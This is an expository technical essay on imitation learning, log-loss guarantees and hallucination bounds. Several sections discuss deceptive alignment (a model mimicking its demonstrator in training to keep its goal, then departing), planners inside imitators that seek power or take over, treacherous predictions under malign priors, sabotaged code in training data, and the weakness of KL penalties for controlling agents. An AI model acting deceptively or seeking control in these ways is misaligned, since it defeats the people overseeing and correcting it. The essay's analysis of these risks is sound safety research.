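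The adversarial type involves an agent with different goals. In Hubinger's case, *deceptive alignment*, the model itself is that agent. It matches the demonstrator during training so that training does not change its goal, and it departs from the demonstrator later. This is impossible at the true optimum, because a departure on any context raises the loss on that context. Before the optimum, a deceptive model and an honest one can have the same loss on everything the developers test.

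Hubinger's conclusion needs a qualification because people outside the developer's control can also be adversaries. Someone who posts sabotaged code on the internet becomes a small part of the demonstrator, so the model that minimizes the log loss writes sabotaged code as often as the demonstrator does in the same contexts.

### Would a good imitator do what no human has done?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the optimum to the risk of human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very bad imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one. They conclude that an advanced imitator, being good at imitation, would very likely do neither. They contrast imitators with reinforcement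 learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible, and they want regulators to treat the two differently.

The argument relies on both what humans could not do and what they would not do. No human has taken over the world, but that is presumably because nobody was able to, and there are no recordings of people who had the chance. This weakens the first half of the argument for any imitator that becomes more powerful than a person, because it would face situations the demonstrators never did. The second half holds up better, since we know a good deal about how people feel about the death of everyone they love. But "very few humans" is not none, and a perfect imitator of a large population would imitate those few people too.

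Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper on six objections, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator taking over its behavior. One comes from Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well should learn something like the planning process, though not exactly. A human plans over a limited period and wants only so much of anything, and the model might learn a version without those limits. Such a planner could have reasons to acquire power even if the human did not. Krueger also noted that mistakes in imitating a human may be fairly harmless, and that developers could restrict the model class to exclude planners.

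Cohen and Hutter restate the objection in four steps. First, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would". Second, the imitator will find some human actions that the simpler concept describes best. Third, it will then act optimally in similar contexts. Fourth, the optimal way to accomplish X usually involves taking control of humanity, to be sure of getting X.

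They reject the second and third steps. Against the second, they argue that no human has ever acted optimally in the sense the fourth step requires. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is working very hard, but is not taking over the world to make sure the wording is right. The objection therefore takes competence to mean ordinary diligence when describing the data, but unlimited optimization when predicting the imitator. Against the third, they argue that a predictor has to account for its whole dataset, and that a model in which people act like people nearly everywhere but optimally in contexts A, B and C is more complicated than one in which they act like people throughout.

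Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator probably won't settle on a wrong hypothesis just because it is close to the right one. They reason that training scores a hypothesis by how well it fits the data, so if a small edit would improve the fit, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that edit.

Whether this reply works depends on how many recorded decisions distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose that describing the human limits takes 20 extra bits, so a learner that favors simplicity starts with odds of about a million to one for the unlimited planner. Suppose also that on each recorded decision where the hypotheses differ, the unlimited planner gives half as much probability as the limited one to what the person did. Twenty such decisions make the odds even, and forty make them about a million to one for the limited planner. A dataset of ordinary human life must contain vastly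 more than forty occasions on which someone settled for good enough. A narrow dataset, such as moves in a game where the limits never mattered, might contain none, and then the recordings would not help rule out Krueger's planner.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents that training keeps close to a purely predictive base model. An argument for the safety of imitators, such as Cohen and Hutter's, therefore applies to the base model, but needs further work before it applies to the agent that developers build from that model.

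### What counts as optimal

Any imitator with the lowest possible log loss could be modified to attack the computer's operating system and then return the same probabilities. The log loss depends only on those probabilities, so the modified model is also optimal. Taken literally, Hubinger's definition therefore excludes every loss that depends only on a model's outputs, so the log loss fails the definition, as the proxy reward does.

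Hubinger replies that the model's output should include everything it does to the world, including the attack. That repairs the definition, but recordings of a writer contain only words, so they supply no target for the new outputs, such as what the computer does to its own memory. Lukas Finnveden, who has defended the idea that prediction can be safe at its optimum, would rather leave such side channels out of the definition. Cohen and Hutter give a reason to expect few of them in practice. Engineers design computers to run programs without stray physical effects, so a subroutine inside the imitator would have no experience of affecting the outside world that way and no reason to look for a method. This seems right as a claim about what training is likely to produce, whereas Gibbs' inequality holds for every model.

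A second difficulty is that a loss function has no optimum until someone specifies the data. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* requires good behavior in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, and a footnote explains this as optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters. That wording is too strong for the log loss. On the ten passes through the junction, the true distribution p has an average loss of 0.829, while a model that knew each driver's choice in advance would have a loss of zero. An imitator's target must be a distribution over what the demonstrator might do, and no list of data points contains that distribution.

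In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Finnveden discusses where such a distribution could come from. If a person labels the data, the correct output for a new input is the label that person would have given it. Internet text has no such labeler, so a language model given the opening "Hi I'm Lukas and" has to infer what sort of person would write that, and about what.

The two readings give different numbers for the drivers at the yellow light. Among drivers who accelerated at the first light, the probability of accelerating at the second is 0.65. If we picked a random driver and handed them a record showing them accelerating at the first light, the probability would be 0.26, because the record would not make them any more likely to be reckless. The optimal prediction under next-token training on collected text is 0.65.

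The internet is also tiny next to the set of possible prompts, so Finnveden needs an imaginary source of further text. One option is to use what humans would predict if they became extremely good at predicting the existing text, but that is little use for judging models far beyond human ability. Another is to imagine every history that quantum chance could produce from some past date, keep those in which researchers trained the same model on the same data, and average over the text they held back from training. Finnveden thinks this is mostly well defined but admits that it is contrived. Finding the right answer in a new context is easier in robotics and driving, because an engineer can often put a demonstrator there and record what happens.

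Finnveden concedes an exception for predictions that change what they predict. The proof that the log loss is lowest at p requires p to be fixed. Suppose the drivers at the junction see the forecast. If it says that 60% go straight, they split 60–30–10 as before, but if it says that 99% go straight, they follow the crowd and 99% do, with the rest divided equally between right and left. Both forecasts match the drivers perfectly, so both have zero excess loss. But the total loss is 0.898 for the first and 0.063 for the second, so a system trained on the total could learn to make people predictable. An imitator that learns from fixed recordings cannot learn to do this, because its predictions do not change the recordings.

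### Finite data and the prior

Real predictors have finite data, so their predictions also depend on their *prior*, the weight they give to each hypothesis before seeing any data. Microscope AI is a proposal to train a predictor and study what it has learned, without using it as an agent. Hubinger once judged it probably not outer aligned, because perfect prediction would amount to reasoning from the *universal prior*, which covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. Christiano had argued that this prior is malign because some of the programs would simulate intelligent beings who reproduce our data faithfully, then supply a wrong prediction at a well-chosen moment to serve their own ends. Hubinger added that the argument relies on a limit no computer can reach, and that practical approximations might be fine.

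Finnveden answers that imitating a person means predicting what they will do and then doing it, so a flaw in prediction as such would also be a flaw in imitation. But perfect prediction is not the same as reasoning from any particular prior. Different universal priors give different predictions, and the one that predicts best on all the data a model ever encounters does not give treacherous answers, because they are inaccurate. Finnveden therefore classes malign priors as a problem of *inner alignment*, the question of whether training finds a model that pursues the objective at all.

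That reply seems correct about the objective, but it gives little reassurance to anyone training a model. Finnveden acknowledges that it is very hard to tell whether a model is optimal, since a bad one could do well on all the training and validation data and fail only in use.

Even without simulated beings, the prior has the most influence on predictions of the actions that matter most. Suppose that 1,000 recordings of the operator contain no instance of C. A Bayesian predictor that starts with one imaginary observation of each action gives C a probability of 1/1,003. One that starts with a hundredth of an observation of each gives it about 1 in 100,000. The true rate is 1 in 10,000, about a tenth of the first estimate and ten times the second, and the recordings give no reason to prefer either.

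Such differences matter when developers use the imitator to restrain a reward-seeking agent, as in the penalty KL(q‖p)/β. Cohen and colleagues show that when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, limiting an advanced agent's KL from it does not reliably control the agent. In the three-action example, a policy that always takes C has a KL of 9.2 nats from the operator's exact distribution, but only 6.9 nats from the predictor that started with one imaginary observation of each action.

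## What a small excess loss guarantees about behavior

No trained imitator reaches zero excess loss, so its users need to know how far its behavior can depart from the demonstrator's when the excess is small. Let p and q be the demonstrator's and the imitator's distributions over whole sequences, and let K be the excess loss per sequence, KL(p‖q).

Pick an event E that either happens in a sequence or does not, such as a crash. We can score a sequence in two stages, first on whether E happened and then on everything else about it. The excess loss splits between the stages, as it does between the steps of a sequence, and neither part can be negative. With a = p(E) and b = q(E), the first stage alone gives

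$$K\;\ge\;a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

If the demonstrator never produces E, then a = 0 and only −ln(1 − b) remains on the right. Rearranging gives

$$q(E)\le 1-e^{-K}$$

No tighter bound is possible. Suppose an imitator copies the demonstrator perfectly with probability e^(−K) and otherwise produces E. It assigns each of the demonstrator's sequences e^(−K) times the true probability, so its loss on every recording is exactly K higher than the demonstrator's, and it produces E with probability 1 − e^(−K).

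With K = 0.01, the probability of E is at most 0.995%. With K = 10, it is at most 99.995%, which rules out almost nothing. An excess of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to K = 10 over a text of 1,000 tokens. An imitator with that excess could have a 0.995% chance at each token of writing something the demonstrator never would, and then only about one in 22,000 of its 1,000-token texts would be free of such tokens.

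Another imitator with the same excess loss is harmless. Suppose the demonstrator prefers "but" to "however" nine times out of ten and the imitator uses them equally often. Each such choice adds 0.368 nats of excess loss on average, so 27 of them in a text add about 10 nats, and the total loss doesn't distinguish this imitator from the previous one.

*Pinsker's inequality* covers every event, including those the demonstrator does produce:

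$$TV(p,q)\le\sqrt{K/2}$$

The inequality follows from the two-outcome formula above. As a function of b, the right-hand side is zero at b = a and has slope (b − a)/(b(1 − b)). Since b(1 − b) is at most 1/4, the slope is at least 4|b − a| in magnitude, so the right-hand side is at least 2(b − a)². Applying this bound to the event on which p and q differ most gives the inequality.

| Excess loss K per sequence | Most probability on a never-demonstrated event | Largest difference on any event (Pinsker) |
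|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 22.4% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | no bound |

The bound in the last column is close to exact for events with probability near 50%. Moving a probability from 50% to 57% adds 0.0099 nats of excess loss. The bound is loose for rare events, where the two-outcome formula gives a tighter one. The operator chose the disastrous action C once in 10,000 times. An imitator with an excess loss of 0.01 nats per decision could choose C up to 1.05% of the time, about a hundred times as often. At that rate, the average true value would fall from 0.939 to 0.825.

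### Regret when nobody knows the reward

*Regret* is the demonstrator's average reward minus the imitator's. If r(x) is the reward for sequence x, the regret is

$$\sum_x r(x)\,\big(p(x)-q(x)\big)$$

Suppose an adversary who knows p and q chooses rewards between 0 and 1. The regret is largest when the reward is 1 wherever p(x) exceeds q(x) and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals the total variation distance between p and q. For the overconfident imitator at the junction, the worst reward is 1 for a right turn and 0 otherwise. The drivers turn right 30% of the time and the imitator 10%, so the regret is 0.2.

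An imitator trained only on recordings has no information about the reward, so it can keep regret small for every possible reward only by matching the demonstrator's distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore describe imitation learning as a form of distribution learning, which means estimating an unknown distribution from samples. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets a similar goal, closeness to the expert on every reward between 0 and 1, but averages the reward over steps. This goal is weaker because the imitator has to match only how often the expert takes each action in each situation, not the order of events in a sequence.

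### A guarantee that does not mention the horizon

Developers can rarely measure K. Foster and colleagues proved a guarantee that needs only the number of recordings and the size of the model class. Let Π be a finite class of policies that contains the demonstrator, and pick the policy with the lowest total log loss on n independent recorded sequences. With probability at least 1 − δ, its squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator, over whole sequences, satisfies

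$$D^2\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon H does not appear in the formula because the proof treats each sequence as one draw, so the tokens or actions within a sequence may depend on each other in any way. For a wrong candidate q, the average of √(q(x)/p(x)) over the demonstrator's sequences is 1 − D²/2. Over n independent sequences, the average of the product of these ratios is therefore at most e^(−nD²/2). Minimizing log loss can select q over p only if that product is at least 1, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most e^(−nD²/2). Summing this bound over all |Π| candidates and setting the total equal to δ gives the formula.

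To bound the regret, suppose the total reward of a sequence lies between 0 and R. If the demonstrator is deterministic, always taking the same action in a given context, Foster and colleagues show that the regret is at most 4R·D². The guarantee is weaker for a random demonstrator, because total variation distance can be as large as D, so the regret can be of order R·D. They also give an intermediate bound that depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices affect its reward.

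For example, with 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, D² is at most 0.0198. The regret is at most 0.079R for a deterministic demonstrator and 0.141R for a random one, whether each recording lasts 50 steps or 5,000. Ten times as many recordings would lower these limits to 0.0079R and 0.045R.

The classical analysis of behavior cloning gives a much weaker guarantee. In its simplest form, cloning minimizes the fraction of recorded actions that the imitator gets wrong. On new data that fraction is of order ln(|Π|/δ)/n, and the regret can be as large as RH times the fraction. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the bound grows with the square of the horizon. In the example, with 500 steps, the bound is about 5R, which is more than the total reward available. A car that errs on one step in 1,000, independently across steps, errs at least once on 39% of 500-step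 trips, and an early error can ruin the rest of the trip.

Foster and colleagues avoid the extra factor of H by counting sequences with at least one departure from the demonstrator, rather than individual wrong steps. The chance of a departure is the same whether the demonstrator or the imitator is acting, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance measured on recordings of the demonstrator therefore also applies when the imitator acts on its own.

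Part of the improvement comes from the units, though. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that classification-error cloning has a similar guarantee if the demonstrator and all the candidates are deterministic and training finds a policy with no errors on the recordings. The guarantees differ when some error remains after training. A remaining classification error of 0.001 per step can reduce expected reward by 0.001·RH, while a remaining log loss of 0.001 reduces it by about 0.001R. But that log loss is a total for the sequence, so at 500 steps it is 0.000002 nats per step. A developer who knows only the loss per token has to multiply it by H to get the total, as with the text of 1,000 tokens.

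The bound can also depend on the horizon through the size of the class. ln|Π| grows in proportion to H if the policy has a separate rule for every step, but it need not grow with H if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If the class does not contain the demonstrator, the bound gains an error term that more recordings do not remove.

### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

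Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks whose length they could vary. Walker2d is a simulated two-legged figure that has to walk, and BeamRider is an Atari game about shooting enemies. In each, the demonstrator was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning that always took the action it rated highest. The imitator had the same architecture but started from random weights, so the model class was certain to contain the demonstrator. They rescaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average total reward did not grow with the horizon.

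When the researchers raised the horizon from 50 to 500 steps, regret on Walker2d hardly changed. On BeamRider it fell slightly, and they suspect this is because longer recordings contain more examples.

In the language task used by Foster and colleagues, one small transformer learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets by closing them in the right order. Another imitated it, scoring 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Regret did grow with string length in this task. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator, which has to be more complex to handle longer strings, and they show that a measure based on the size of its weights grew too. A simple driving game showed a milder version of the same pattern. Their explanation is consistent with the theorem, but weight size is only a rough measure of the complexity of a class, and almost any growth in regret could be attributed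 to a larger class.

Another experiment tested whether the loss predicts performance, using 500 Walker2d recordings of 500 steps each. Over a training run with log loss, the loss on held-out recordings closely tracked the reward. With squared error, some policies had about the same held-out loss but earned quite different rewards.

### Paying to copy the style

The class Π has to describe everything the demonstrator does, including the parts that do not affect the reward. Suppose a tutor answers yes-or-no questions according to one of 1,000 possible rules. Getting D² below 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 990 recordings. If the tutor also has 1,000 habits of style, such as a preferred greeting, each with two possible forms, there are 2^1000 candidate tutors for the habits alone. The same guarantee then takes about 70,000 recordings, even though the questions are no harder.

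Foster and colleagues prove that, in some cases, any method that learns only from recordings needs more data than one that can also act and query the demonstrator. In their example, the demonstrator takes two actions. The first follows a complicated random pattern, and the second is simple. A learner with only recordings needs a number of them proportional to the pattern's complexity. A learner that can act for itself and ask what the demonstrator would do next can ignore the pattern, get the first action wrong, and learn from a few episodes how to recover. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived.

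Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, propose modeling the reward instead of the demonstrator. They treat a question as the context and an entire answer as one action. A hard mathematics problem has an enormous number of correct solutions, but someone who wants a solution needs only one. They assume that the learner has a finite list of possible reward functions that includes the true one. When rewards are 0 or 1, each function accepts some answers and rejects the rest.

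The gap between matching the demonstrator's reward and matching its distribution is widest when the list has a single scheme that accepts every answer. A learner then needs no data to match the reward, but no number of recordings is enough to match the distribution on questions not in the recordings.

Maximum likelihood can fail in this setting. Suppose one question has 200 possible answers. Scheme A accepts 100 of them, scheme B accepts 101, and they share one answer. Scheme B is correct, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. Developers build one policy for each scheme, and each policy chooses evenly among the answers its scheme accepts. Each recording has probability 1/100 under A's policy and 1/101 under B's, so maximum likelihood picks A however many recordings there are, and the imitator is right 1% of the time. Joshi and colleagues prove that the accuracy in such cases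 can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Part of the problem is that the model class does not contain the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues show that the obvious remedy, allowing every policy that gives only answers accepted by some scheme on the list, can also fail, because several policies then fit the recordings equally well and some of them are nearly always wrong on new questions. This is less worrying in practice, since the failure occurs only if the trained network learns one of the bad policies.

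Their alternative keeps a weight on every scheme, starting at 1. For each training question it works as follows:

1. It chooses the answer whose accepting schemes have the greatest total weight.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer and sets the weight of every scheme that rejects that answer to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every remaining scheme that rejects the learner's own answer.

If the demonstrations are always correct, the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of schemes, even though it never finds out whether its own answers were right. The learner's answer has at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds, and the total weight never rises above |R|. The true scheme's weight doubles with every mistake, so after M mistakes it is 2^M, which cannot exceed |R|. With about a million schemes,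 the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, regardless of the demonstrator's style.

For a target regret of ε, the method needs on the order of ln|R|/ε demonstrations if the demonstrator always answers correctly, and ln|R|/ε² if it may not. It has not been tried on a language model, and a direct implementation needs a weight for every possible setting of a reward model's parameters, which is infeasible for a large network. Its guarantee also covers only the rewards on the list. If the operator's developers had listed just the proxy reward, which scores C highest, this learner would take C every time. Matching the distribution takes more data but gives a guarantee for every bounded reward, including unlisted ones.

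Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, let the learner give several answers and count only the best one. They keep the known finite list of rewards and allow an arbitrary demonstrator. With one answer, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations in the worst case, which they prove is unavoidable. With k ≥ 2 answers, it needs on the order of 1/ε, and the full rate is (ln|R|/ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε.

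Suppose one of two answers is correct and the demonstrator picks it 52% of the time. It takes about 1,700 demonstrations to tell with 95% confidence which answer the demonstrator favors, and about four times as many if the rate is 51%. A learner that may give both answers needs no demonstrations. This comparison favors the learner, because its best answer is judged against a single answer from the demonstrator. The comparison suits tasks such as programming, where running tests can identify the good answer. Chakraborty and Ma leave open the case of an unreliable checker.

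A stricter standard requires one policy to do well under every reward on the list at once. The 1/ε rate still holds under this standard, but for small ε the benefit of a larger k can disappear.

### When the recordings are noisy

Sometimes the demonstrator is an imperfect version of the person or model that developers want to match. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supposes that at each step the recorded action comes from a clean expert with probability 1 − η and from a noise distribution with probability η. The theorem of Foster and colleagues still holds, but it guarantees that the imitator is close to the noisy expert, not the clean one.

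Recovering the clean expert from noisy recordings can take far more data. Sriraman and colleagues show that the number of recordings needed can grow as (1 − η)^(−H), even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution exactly, because a sequence stays clean for H steps with probability (1 − η)^H. With 1% noise and 1,000 tokens, that is about one sequence in 23,000, and the others may contain little information about what the expert does late in a clean run. Having the imitator always take its most likely action does not solve this, because it still has to learn which action that is in contexts the recordings rarely reach. This growth is a worst case. If a slip does not affect what follows, as with many typos, the later steps of a noisy recording are still informative.

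Online learning removes the exponential. The imitator produces a sequence and the noisy expert labels each context in it, so a wrong label affects one step instead of everything after it. This is close to *on-policy distillation* in language modeling, in which a student model writes text and a teacher model scores it token by token. For clean experts, Foster and colleagues proved that online learning cannot improve on log-loss cloning for every class that contains the demonstrator, so the noise accounts for the difference.

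The online rates depend on the assumptions. With known noise, the algorithm of Sriraman and colleagues brings the expected squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert down to order

$$\frac{H}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}}$$

after n rounds. If the noise is unknown but the clean expert is deterministic, they obtain

$$\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^2\,n}$$

where α is an upper limit on the noise rate, ρ is the most probability that the noise gives to any one action, and α(1 + ρ) must be below 1. The horizon does not appear in the second rate. With α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.01, the noise raises the bound by a factor of only 1.6.

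They tested a practical version on two tasks, the first of which was adding 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out the intermediate steps. With a clean expert, most methods worked, and ordinary cloning learned fastest. They then corrupted 20% of the expert's tokens and made everything after the first error random. Their method still reached perfect accuracy, while ordinary cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million queries to the expert. The main difference from standard distillation is that the student always writes its most likely token during training, so its own sampling errors do not lead it into contexts where the expert's labels are useless.

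The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The clean teacher was a one-billion-parameter Gemma model that solved 60% of them. The noisy teacher was the same model sampled at a temperature so high that it solved none. Only one variant of the new method learned anything from the noisy teacher. With the clean teacher, every online method did far better than cloning, which the theory of noisy experts does not explain. The student in that experiment had only 270 million parameters, so it probably could not represent its teacher.

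## What a limited set of demonstrations leaves open

The guarantee for log-loss cloning relies on a limited class of candidate policies. If the imitator can be any distribution, the one with the lowest loss on a set of recordings gives each recorded sequence its share of the data, by Gibbs' inequality. This did little harm at the junction, where ten passes covered all three actions, but whole texts almost never repeat. On a million different texts, the minimizer gives each text a probability of one in a million and every other text a probability of zero. Its training loss is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats per text. If people's texts have an entropy of 2,000 nats each, the demonstrator's own distribution has a training loss of about 2,000 nats per text.

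Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such a memorizer, which repeats one of the recorded texts at random, makes no errors if those texts contain none. Neither does a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. But both are poor estimates of the distribution that the texts came from. They give zero probability to nearly everything people will write next, so their loss on new text is infinite. An imitator with a finite loss on new text has to put probability on text it has not seen, without knowing which unseen text is correct.

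### How much probability to set aside

Suppose the recordings are statements of people's birthdays. Each is correct and concerns one of 1,000 people, picked uniformly at random. After 1,609 statements, about 800 of the people will have come up, so the next statement has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. The probability that the next recording will be something absent from the sample is called the *missing mass*.

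A learner who does not know how many people there are can still estimate the missing mass, by taking the fraction of recordings that occur exactly once. I. J. Good published this *Good–Turing estimate* in 1953, and Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to Alan Turing. To see why it works, set one recording aside and look for it among the others. It will be missing from them exactly when it occurred once, so the fraction of singletons is the fraction of recordings that would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. In symbols, an outcome x with probability p(x) is absent from N recordings with probability (1 − p(x))^N, which gives

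$$E[\text{missing mass}]=\sum_x p(x)(1-p(x))^{N},\qquad E[\text{singleton fraction}]=\sum_x p(x)(1-p(x))^{N-1}$$

The two averages differ by at most 1/N. In the birthday example, about 322 of the 1,609 statements will be singletons, which is 20%.

The estimate is reliable for any distribution once the sample is large. A bound that Kalai and colleagues take from McAllester and Ortiz puts it within 5.9 percentage points of the missing mass with 99% confidence after 10,000 recordings, and within 0.6 points after a million. The ten passes through the junction are too few for the estimate to be useful. The single left turn makes it 10%, but the missing mass was zero because the drivers had no fourth option.

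To minimize log loss on new recordings, an imitator must set aside exactly this much probability. If the missing mass is M and the imitator gives a total probability of m to everything unseen, the two-outcome formula from the previous section, with a = M and b = m, gives a lower bound on its excess loss that is zero only when m = M. With M = 0.2, the excess loss is at least 0.044 nats per statement for m = 0.1 and 0.429 for m = 0.01, and it is infinite for m = 0. The imitator therefore does best by talking about unseen people as often as the demonstrator does. But unlike the demonstrator, it doesn't know their birthdays, and it can do no better than give each of 365 dates the same probability. When it generates its own statements, 20% of them concern people it has no data on, and on average 364 in 365 of those are wrong.

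### Generating valid text and recognizing it

Kalai and colleagues extend this reasoning from birthdays to errors of any kind by comparing generation with classification. Divide the plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the demonstrator produces only valid strings. Then set a test in which half the items are strings from the demonstrator and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The task, which they call *Is-It-Valid*, is to tell the two kinds apart. Any language model can take this test if we count a string as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Their theorem relates the model's misclassification rate on the test, err_iiv, to the probability err that it generates an error:

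$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the fraction of the demonstrator's strings and the fraction of the model's strings that fall in the set the model classifies as valid.

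The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately. Each error that the model counts as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so these errors add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. For the valid strings that the model counts as errors, twice their weight in the test equals the demonstrator's total probability below the threshold. The model's own total below the threshold is within δ of that. At most |V|/|E| of the model's total can be on valid strings, since there are at most |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must be on errors.

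The birthday example has 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The comparison below covers four imitators, three that have seen 800 of the birthdays and one that is assumed to know all 1,000.

| Imitator | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals the demonstrator | 0 | 0 | −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the 800 birthdays it has seen | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.003 | 0 | infinite |
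| Sets aside 0.2 and spreads it over all dates for the other 200 people | 0.1 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.199 | 1.18 |
| Gives all 365,000 statements the same probability | 0.5 | 0 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 5.90 |

The bound does not force any errors on the exact optimum of the log loss, which passes the test perfectly because it gives every true statement a probability of 1/1,000, far above the threshold. But reaching that optimum requires seeing every birthday. In this small world, it takes about 6,900 statements before the expected number of people still missing drops below one. Real facts have a much longer tail, and Kalai and colleagues consider the data needed for an exact match prohibitive.

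The theorem also fails to rule out the memorizer, because its δ is large. So the theorem only counts against calibrated imitators, and the case that real ones are calibrated depends on the log loss. Suppose we multiply the probability of every string above the threshold by a factor s and rescale so the total is 1 again. At s = 1, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to s is the model's probability above the threshold minus the demonstrator's, whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, some small rescaling lowers the loss, so a model that is flexible enough to make this adjustment and is trained to a minimum has a δ of zero.

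This argument is about the expected loss on new text. On the recordings alone, the memorizer's δ is also zero, because it counts every recording as valid. The theorem therefore applies to a model that developers have kept from overfitting, and implies little about one trained to the lowest possible training loss. OpenAI's GPT-4 also provides some direct evidence, since it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the same as calibration of generated text.

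### Facts that appear once

The clearest application is to facts with no pattern behind them. Kalai and colleagues consider questions that each have one correct answer, chosen at random and independently, so that knowing some answers does not help with the rest. Their *singleton rate* is the fraction of training examples that answer a question no other example answers. They prove that, with 99% probability, any learner's error rate is at least the singleton rate minus δ and two correction terms. They conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

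That figure is approximate, with corrections of 2/364 for birthdays and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorizes what it has seen and guesses uniformly elsewhere. With 100 million examples its error rate is at most 20.1%, so at that scale the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate any calibrated learner can achieve.

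Including honest "I don't know" replies in the recordings doesn't solve the problem of missing demonstrations. If the demonstrator answers each question with some probability and otherwise says "I don't know", the log loss is lowest when the imitator abstains on each question as often as the demonstrator does. Its abstentions then reflect what the demonstrator didn't know, rather than what the recordings left out.

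Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the singleton bound, without questions or abstentions. It requires stricter calibration. For every z, rather than at one threshold, the pieces of information that the model generates with probability z must also have an average probability of z in natural text. They also assume that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. At 99% confidence, their correction for the ratio of true to false statements is 300 times that ratio. For birthdays this is 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound is nearly uninformative. The earlier bound is better suited to facts with vastly more false versions, such as who ate what, where and when. The later theorem improves on it for facts with a few hundred false versions.

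Both results also imply that a model has no statistical reason to get some facts wrong. Kalai and Vempala give the examples of arithmetic, which follows rules, and references to published articles, which usually appear many times. Yet language models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one cause, so the missing mass cannot account for every fabrication.

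Developers can reduce guessing after pretraining. The theorem does not rule this out, because a model that consults a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is badly calibrated. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. They tested four leading models on 4,326 factual questions with a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty.

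### Covering everything valid and nothing else

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that even unlimited data usually would not let a learner avoid errors and still cover everything valid. In the paper's setting, the valid strings form an unknown set K from a countable list of candidate sets, and the learner sees random draws from K. A learner is *consistent* if the chance that its model can produce anything invalid goes to zero as the data grow. It has *breadth* if the chance that its model can produce every unseen member of K goes to one. The paper relates breadth to a finite forward KL and consistency to a finite reverse KL. The log loss therefore requires breadth, because the loss is infinite if the model gives any valid string zero probability, while invalid strings raise the loss only by taking probability away from valid ones.

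Suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all of them except one. Even a million examples can't show whether a missing number is forbidden or just hasn't come up yet. A learner that always covers every number is inconsistent if one is forbidden. A learner that always leaves out the smallest number it hasn't seen will eventually be right if one is forbidden, but it will never cover every number if none is.

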